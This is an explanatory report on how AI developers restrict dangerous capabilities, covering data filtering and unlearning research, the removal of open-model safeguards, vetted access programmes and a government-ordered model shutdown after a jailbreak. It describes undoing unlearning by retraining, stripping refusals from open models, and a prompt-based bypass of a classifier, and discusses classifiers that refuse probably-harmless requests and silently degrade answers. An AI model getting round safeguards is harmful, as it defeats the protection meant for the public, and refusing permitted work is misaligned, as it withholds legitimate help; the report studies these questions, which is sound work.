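Removal may last longer when the training data is filtered more finely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes removing medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. With this filter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The researchers then retrained each model until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times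 as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, compared with 1.5 times as many for the document filter.

The medical experiment showed a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two experiments used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so neither figure applies generally. In the medical experiment, larger models needed less retraining to regain the capability, in proportion to their original training, so it is risky to extend either result to the largest models.

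Filtering can also weaken neighbouring subjects. After Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of a small model's training text, the model did only as well in biology as an ordinary model would have if trained with about 95% less computing. Even their weaker filter carried a 7% penalty outside biology, because related fields depend on biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because they replaced some of the removed text with other scientific documents.

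### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlike filtering the training data, unlearning can be used on a model that already exists, and it costs far less than retraining. But in most tests, the knowledge is still in the model afterward.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the finished weights should not depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

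I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so if the model did much better than guessing, it must have retained them through unlearning. With each of the three unlearning methods they tried, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning. Guessing accounts for part of that figure, because the questions were multiple choice, but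 most of the knowledge had evidently survived.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why a model's answers are a poor guide to the capabilities it retains. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two responded almost identically, even to Korean text. They also trained a blank network to imitate the English-only model. A tester who only asked questions could not have told the three models apart. But when all three were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the English-only model, while the formerly blank network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

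The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn the capability in one model and then use distillation to train a blank network on that model's answers. Because starting from a blank network is expensive, Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

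In UNDO, the developer uses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old model to destroy, and β to set the scale of the noise. More damage makes the removal last longer but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest, on Korean and simple arithmetic, UNDO lasted as long as perfect filtering with 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

UNDO was less impressive on a more realistic model, a 2-billion-parameter one from Google. It slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by nearly 5%, and other methods offered about as good a trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair, since the text they used for it amounted to only 0.015% of the original training data. If so, lasting unlearning may require a large part of the computation that retraining would.

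Other researchers have looked for cheaper protection. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that one standard method leaves the weights in a narrow valley, where a small push is enough to undo the unlearning. A sturdier version looks for weights θ that still work after the worst small change δ:

minimise over θ: the largest value of loss(θ + δ), for all δ within a set limit

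This limit is a weakness because someone who keeps training the model will eventually exceed it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against harmful retraining, including one of this type. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release, though in a few runs harmfulness stayed low or returned only as the model lost general ability. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing open-weight models, also found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful.

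### Open models without their safeguards

Trained refusals are even easier to undo. In a Financial Times investigation from May 2026, published in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. In the newspaper's tests, altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware. The download figure does not show how many people wanted such answers, because models without refusals also appeal to people who are just tired of refusals.

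Google called the technique a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its own before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta does not publish models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what its weights already contain, so it still matters what the developer left out of the training data. OpenAI trained its open GPT-OSS models on filtered data. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in the same investigation that a model trained without dangerous material might also fail to detect when someone was using it maliciously.

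The medical filtering experiment offers some reassurance on that point. After the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, those whose training data had been filtered word by word refused such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse other requests notably more often. They had apparently learned to recognise an unfamiliar subject. But they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train such a model to help with one part of a removed field and refuse another.

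Some open models will attempt dangerous tasks without anyone first removing their safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep copying and sharing them. A licence also does little to control what people do with the copies. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence explicitly prohibited this.

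### What a developer can promise a regulator

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that no form of unlearning, even retraining without the offending documents, can guarantee that a model can't help anyone make a chemical weapon. A company can leave out a specific dangerous item, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But formulas for toxic molecules can follow from ordinary high-school chemistry, and removing all of that would ruin the model for legitimate work. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows, since one harmless-looking detail might be the only thing they're missing.

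Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They recommend that regulators and judges decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each field and hold companies to that standard. This suits privacy and copyright, where a court can award compensation to the victim of an occasional failure. It works less well for weapons, because a single failure could be catastrophic and a regulator would want to know how much effort it would take to cause one.

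Companies can make narrower promises, but each promise needs to specify whom the safeguards are meant to stop. A company that uses trained refusals and classifiers can promise to restrict its own customers' access to a capability, as long as it keeps the weights secure and repairs the safeguards when people find ways around them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and can probably remove the refusals quickly. Ordinary unlearning makes the capability harder for customers to get, but the evidence does not support a claim that a model with published weights lacks it.

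Data filtering can support a stronger promise. A developer could promise that a published model, without access to outside documents, will stay below a stated score on a stated test even after someone retrains it on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and a regulator could check this. The promise would cover only people with limited data and expertise, and so far there is good evidence for it only in biology and in fairly small models. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the models tested were no larger.

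Even that promise would weaken with time, because the published weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper and retraining methods improve. Once one capable group has retrained an open model and posted the result, everyone else can download it, so the regulator has to consider the most capable attacker willing to share, as well as the typical user.

### How much time does restriction buy?

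A restriction that eventually fails may still be worth having if defenders use the delay. Anthropic applied this reasoning in Project Glasswing. In April 2026, it released Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, called the decision necessary and the alternatives far worse. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, from July, reports that Anthropic expected many others to develop comparable models within six to twelve months.

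Some researchers doubted from the start that Mythos had much of a lead. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which all eight models tested, including a small open one, spotted a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find it first. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

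AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, was about equal in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

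The shorter gap comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were few of them and a model may fail through poor planning over many steps rather than a lack of cyber skill. AISI also did not tune the open models for the tests, and Dennison found that the harness, the software around a model, could matter more than the choice of model. The true gap may therefore be somewhat shorter.

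The release of GLM-5.3 was a test of what happens when the time runs out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the model reached the level of Mythos Preview, and its weights were public within six months of Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. In July, Dennison had thought that this kind of working exploit was out of reach for open models.

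More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had become an open model in April. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called Black October, he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous. He noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that security teams were under strain but coping.

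His observation doesn't settle whether the restriction was worthwhile. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had been using Mythos for months to find and repair flaws. The relative calm that followed could mean people had exaggerated the danger, or that the head start had worked. An open release in April would have given attackers the same capability before any of those repairs.

The delay also helps more in some fields than in others. A software company that fixes a flaw in time protects every customer who installs the update, so even four months can prevent a lot of damage. In biology, defenders have no equivalent of a patch they could send to everyone in that time, so a few months' restriction would do much less, and the durability of the removal itself matters more.

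## How do AI companies decide who gets a restricted capability?

While a restriction lasts, the developers of closed models mostly decide for themselves which defenders and scientists still get the capability. They run trusted access programmes, in which they vet users and give the approved ones a restricted capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all started or expanded such programmes for computer security in 2026.

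The programmes depend on blocking, not removal, so a company can admit or expel someone by changing the settings of an account.

### OpenAI's levels of access

In February, OpenAI set out its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals who passed an automated identity check would be refused less often when doing security work, and a few partner organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security.

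By May the programme had three levels. Ordinary users of GPT‑5.5 had the standard safeguards. Approved defenders used the same model with looser classifiers, which allowed tasks such as analysing malicious software, ranking vulnerabilities and checking patches. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could use GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI illustrated the levels with the request about the React flaw described earlier, where the warning to ordinary users also invited them to apply to the programme.

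OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from using its models to steal login details, avoid detection, keep access to a system they had broken into, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. Some of these are part of a realistic security test, since a tester imitating an attacker has to avoid detection.

An approved account is also worth stealing. From June, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems were phishing-resistant.

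OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. The access each tier gives depends on the model. By the end of November, the rules were as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
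| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, no matter how thoroughly OpenAI has checked their identity. In May, they could have had fewer refusals on GPT‑5.5, then the company's main general model. OpenAI said at the time that it expected access to broaden as its checks improved, but it has narrowed for individuals who want the latest models.

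The change came after GPT‑6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. Fortune (2026) reported before the launch that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to start with a group of testers and then extend access through Blue, but three months later Blue loosened Astra's refusals only inside organisations that also had Red.

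OpenAI judges applications on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. Its help article gives no thresholds for these criteria. The last criterion probably favours a large security vendor over a freelance tester, because the vendor can cite all the customers it protects. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Even after approval, the looser setting stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, which limits the damage if someone steals an ordinary employee's account.

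### From Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic began by choosing organisations whose software most needed protection. Its Project Glasswing started in April with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new partners or their countries, so outsiders could not check whether the choices met that criterion.

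OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about who could use models of similar ability. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* contrasted OpenAI's open application process with Anthropic's list of roughly 40 organisations. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance.

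Anthropic has since moved towards taking applications as well. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier. Anthropic now reviews each application for it with the US government instead of deciding alone.

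According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Red Team Access is not open to individuals, and every organisation that has it must also attest to background checks and control over its employees' devices, and can give access to at most 75 people.

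Like OpenAI's identity checks, these requirements do little to control what an approved tester attacks. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but this is the applicant's own statement about future tests.

Approval also comes with conditions. Anthropic's email to one approved customer, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the approval to a single account and to the uses the customer described. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke it. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, and attacks that knock a service offline.

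Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of how much each tier unlocks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, and ran each challenge five times.

| Access | Runs blocked, of 50 | Runs completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
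| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The 16 failures under Red Team Access presumably reflect the limits of the model's skill, since nothing had blocked it. The low figure for Defense Access is partly intended, because that tier is not for carrying out attacks, and the test does not show how often the tier blocks malware analysis. But the low figure is consistent with OpenAI's August result, described earlier, in which lifting only the system-level blocks made little difference to advanced requests. Both companies restore most of the offensive capability only at a level that individuals cannot apply for.

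### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Most people never join one of these programmes and encounter Anthropic's restrictions through Claude Fable, the public version of the model available to approved users as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin.

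A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing does less damage on average when

p · H > (1 − p) · R

which is the same as

p > R ÷ (R + H)

Suppose that answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The company should then refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though almost all the people it refuses could be honest. Vetting helps the company identify people whose requests are less likely to be harmful. If one in 20 members of the public who ask for an exploit were criminals, but only one in 1,000 approved testers were, the company would refuse the public and help the testers.

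The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If it is wide, someone who gets slightly past the classifier still gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get a user only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

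Amazon researchers found a bypass that led to a US export-control order in June. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic put the bypass in the minor category. Every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

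If weaker models can already do the work inside the margin, blocking that work prevents little harm directly. It helps by keeping attackers further from the capabilities that only Fable has. That benefit is hard to measure, while programmers notice at once when their requests are refused.

### Whether users know

When Fable passes a blocked cyber request to a weaker model, it notifies the user. The user can then judge the answer with that in mind, rephrase the request or apply for access.

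Anthropic did not plan to be this open about every restriction. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, quoted the June launch announcement on safeguards connected with the company's ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic said these safeguards would not be visible. Instead of switching to another model, the company would make Fable less effective by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small add-on to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

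A user who is wrongly flagged would get worse work with no refusal to complain about, and might blame the model or the prompt. OpenAI's adjustable refusal boundary raises a similar question, because OpenAI's overview of Astra does not say whether the company tells users when it flags them as high risk. One reason not to warn users is that a warning helps attackers learn what triggers the restriction, but both companies accept that risk when they openly block cyber requests.

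### A slower route for biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates the overlap between good and harmful uses with captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

The classifier decides which requests to allow using a set of written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. To make the classifier more precise, the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts, used them to produce new training examples and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results gained most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for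 professional biology research or drug development.

Scientists can now lose a lot when they don't have access to a restricted capability. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an experiment in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. When outside laboratories tested the designs, nearly 50% worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical work today. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but drug designers who use it get answers from an Opus model instead.

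Scientists can get past the block through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved users get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. Approval for cyber work does not loosen the biology safeguards. In September, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants and expected to admit more scientists soon, but Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, so biologists elsewhere could not get the capability, whatever their qualifications.

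A research job doesn't guarantee that someone can be trusted with a restricted capability. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user from a military research institute who asked for help with a grant application to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. Claude refused, and the user then disguised their location to reach less restricted models. In response to this and four other cases, Anthropic banned accounts and limited some suspicious ones to older models. It didn't name the scientists, to avoid harming research that might be legitimate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the five were planning anything dangerous. But a company that checked only whether applicants worked at a research institution would presumably have approved the chikungunya user.

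### Google's two-week head start

Google adopted trusted access later. In July 2026, it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic noted in *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* that Google had not published selection criteria. In September, Google started the Fairwind Program, which first offered a newer security model. According to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others rely on. The programme already had more than 650 partners. They could give access only to their own security teams and had to use protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

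On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Fairwind members got immediate access, which *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) called guardrail-free. Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google had left off the usual cyber guardrails and wanted time to strengthen its safeguards before a wider release. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, members could not resell or share their access.

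After a wait of about two weeks, Google opened Argon to paying subscribers and developers in mid-October and also widened Fairwind. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian report on the release, describes the public version's safeguards. The model refuses to write exploits or help make biological weapons, and a separate system checks each request in the context of its conversation. Other components check inside the model for signs that a seemingly innocent request is harmful, and a monitor follows the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous.

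Google made the whole public wait while it improved its safeguards. Faced with a similar problem, Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers it knew were too broad, because waiting for better ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's choice was better for the many users who never ask about biology or security, but worse for the few who ask mostly about those subjects. Two weeks was also a short head start for defenders compared with the months that Glasswing's members had.

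### Refusals, appeals and withdrawal

The three companies publish much more about how to get access than about what happens to people they turn away. The table compares their cyber programmes. Its information on Google comes from the launch announcement, and Google may tell applicants more in private.

| | OpenAI (Daybreak) | Anthropic (Cyber Verification Program) | Google (Fairwind) |
|---|---|---|---|
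| Who may apply | Individuals for Blue; organisations for Blue and Red | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for all tiers | Governments, cloud customers and security partners, with no individual route described |
| Criteria | General factors | Lists of required evidence | Priority groups and conditions of use |
| Reasons for a refusal | Support staff said they could not give any | None promised | Not stated |
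| Appeal | None, according to support staff | None described, but applicants can reapply after seven days | Not stated |
| Monitoring | For misuse | Stored data, with human review of automated warnings by default | Not stated |
| Withdrawal | No general rule in the help article | At Anthropic's sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies | Not stated |

The entries on OpenAI's refusals come from a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. A security researcher passed the identity check but could not get approved. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic had approved the same researcher instantly. A colleague on the same team got OpenAI's approval after trying several devices, so the obstacle may have been a software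 fault rather than a judgement about risk, but the researcher had no way to find out. The exchange predates the current rules, and OpenAI may have changed its practice since.

Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, described losing access in July because a paid subscription had lapsed. The user resubscribed but could not get verified, and support staff again said they could not override the result. Anthropic's programme also excludes users of its free plan. Paying does not guarantee approval at either company, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need a paid plan to be considered.

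Anthropic's seven-day rule partly substitutes for an appeal because it lets an applicant send better evidence. But the same company decides again, and an applicant who does not know what was wrong has to guess what to add. None of the three companies describes an outside body that could overturn its decision. A company has some reason to withhold details of a rejection, because a criminal could use them to improve a false application, but it could still let an independent reviewer see the file.

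Monitoring also has a drawback for honest users. Security teams handle confidential material, including unrepaired flaws, and Anthropic requires most of them to let it store their data. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own cloud servers and have the customer do any human review by default. Until that system is ready, some customers with an exemption can take part without data storage.

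### What the blocking costs

Campbell and colleagues' study of a student defence competition, discussed earlier, is still the clearest measurement of models wrongly refusing defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models block most cyber work, so today's classifiers also seem likely to refuse legitimate work that resembles an attack.

Anthropic's own benchmark results give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, but Fable's safeguards pass flagged tasks to a weaker model, which probably explains most of the gap. An average loss of five points is modest for an ordinary programmer, but a security engineer would lose more.

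The companies have reduced some of these errors. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupt an average coding session about 60% less often than Fable 5's did. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the new model look for vulnerabilities. The safeguards still block penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs. The 60% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining interruptions are mistakes.

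Individual complaints suggest what the mistakes are like. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked during security work with Claude and getting approval a few days after applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, developers of security software wrote that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable for them, and that Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, which did not yet offer a way to do so. Anthropic now accepts applications through some outside platforms. People with complaints are more likely to post than people without them, so these accounts don't show how often the process fails.

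At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said that some users would find them frustrating. It argues that accepting false alarms allows it to release the model's other capabilities widely, and that misuse in a field such as biology could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary block with a quick way around it. The argument is weaker for a researcher who has no way around the block, because the people blocked by false alarms are mostly not the people who benefit from the wide release.

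The results of defenders with access suggest that access matters, though it is unknown what those who were refused could have achieved. Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Weaker public models would have found some of these, so the number overstates what the restricted capability added. Still, hospitals and small software firms outside the programme also have vulnerabilities, and they have fewer engineers to look for them.

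## Can a government order a capability withdrawn?

Companies can run their access programmes only as long as governments let them. The clearest case so far of a government taking an AI capability away from its users began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, no customer could use either model. Both were available again by 1 July. The order covered both models in full, although officials were mainly worried about their hacking capabilities, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

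### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders on Tuesday, 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the launch.

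On Thursday night Amazon called the administration to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The call surprised observers because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

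The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models anywhere or transferring them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. For individuals, the term means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff, possibly including people it needed to repair the safeguards.

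Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address in Texas does not show that a customer is a US citizen, and many American companies employ foreigners. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but it is hard to see what else the company could have done about Fable that evening. Anthropic knew all of Mythos 5's few customers, so with more notice it might have kept that model running for their American staff.

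The shutdown affected users with no connection to the government's concern. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models and employs developers in Canada. A weakness in the safeguards had prompted the order, but Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main bodies looking for such weaknesses, also lost access while it was evaluating the models.

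### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no details. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

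Officials may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If this was a serious motive, repairing Fable's safeguards could not have addressed it, because someone with access to Mythos does not need to get past them.

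Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen it used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic repeated the work with Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same vulnerabilities. Even Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models, could write the one exploit that Fable had produced.

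Outside experts who commented mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, who had reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models don't also present. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many of them presumably wanted the models back for their own work, but they were also the people best placed to judge how useful the bypass was to an attacker.

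Anthropic's tests show that Amazon did not get any unusual capability out of Fable. They are weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have got out of it, because a flaw that Haiku can exploit does not test the skills that only Fable and Mythos have. Mowshowitz proposed a better experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Someone would use Amazon's technique on Fable to attack real, unpatched code in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5 could not. The attacker would not be told where the flaw is, and the results would be compared with attempts using the weaker models. If Fable does no better, the technique has not unlocked the dangerous part of the capability.

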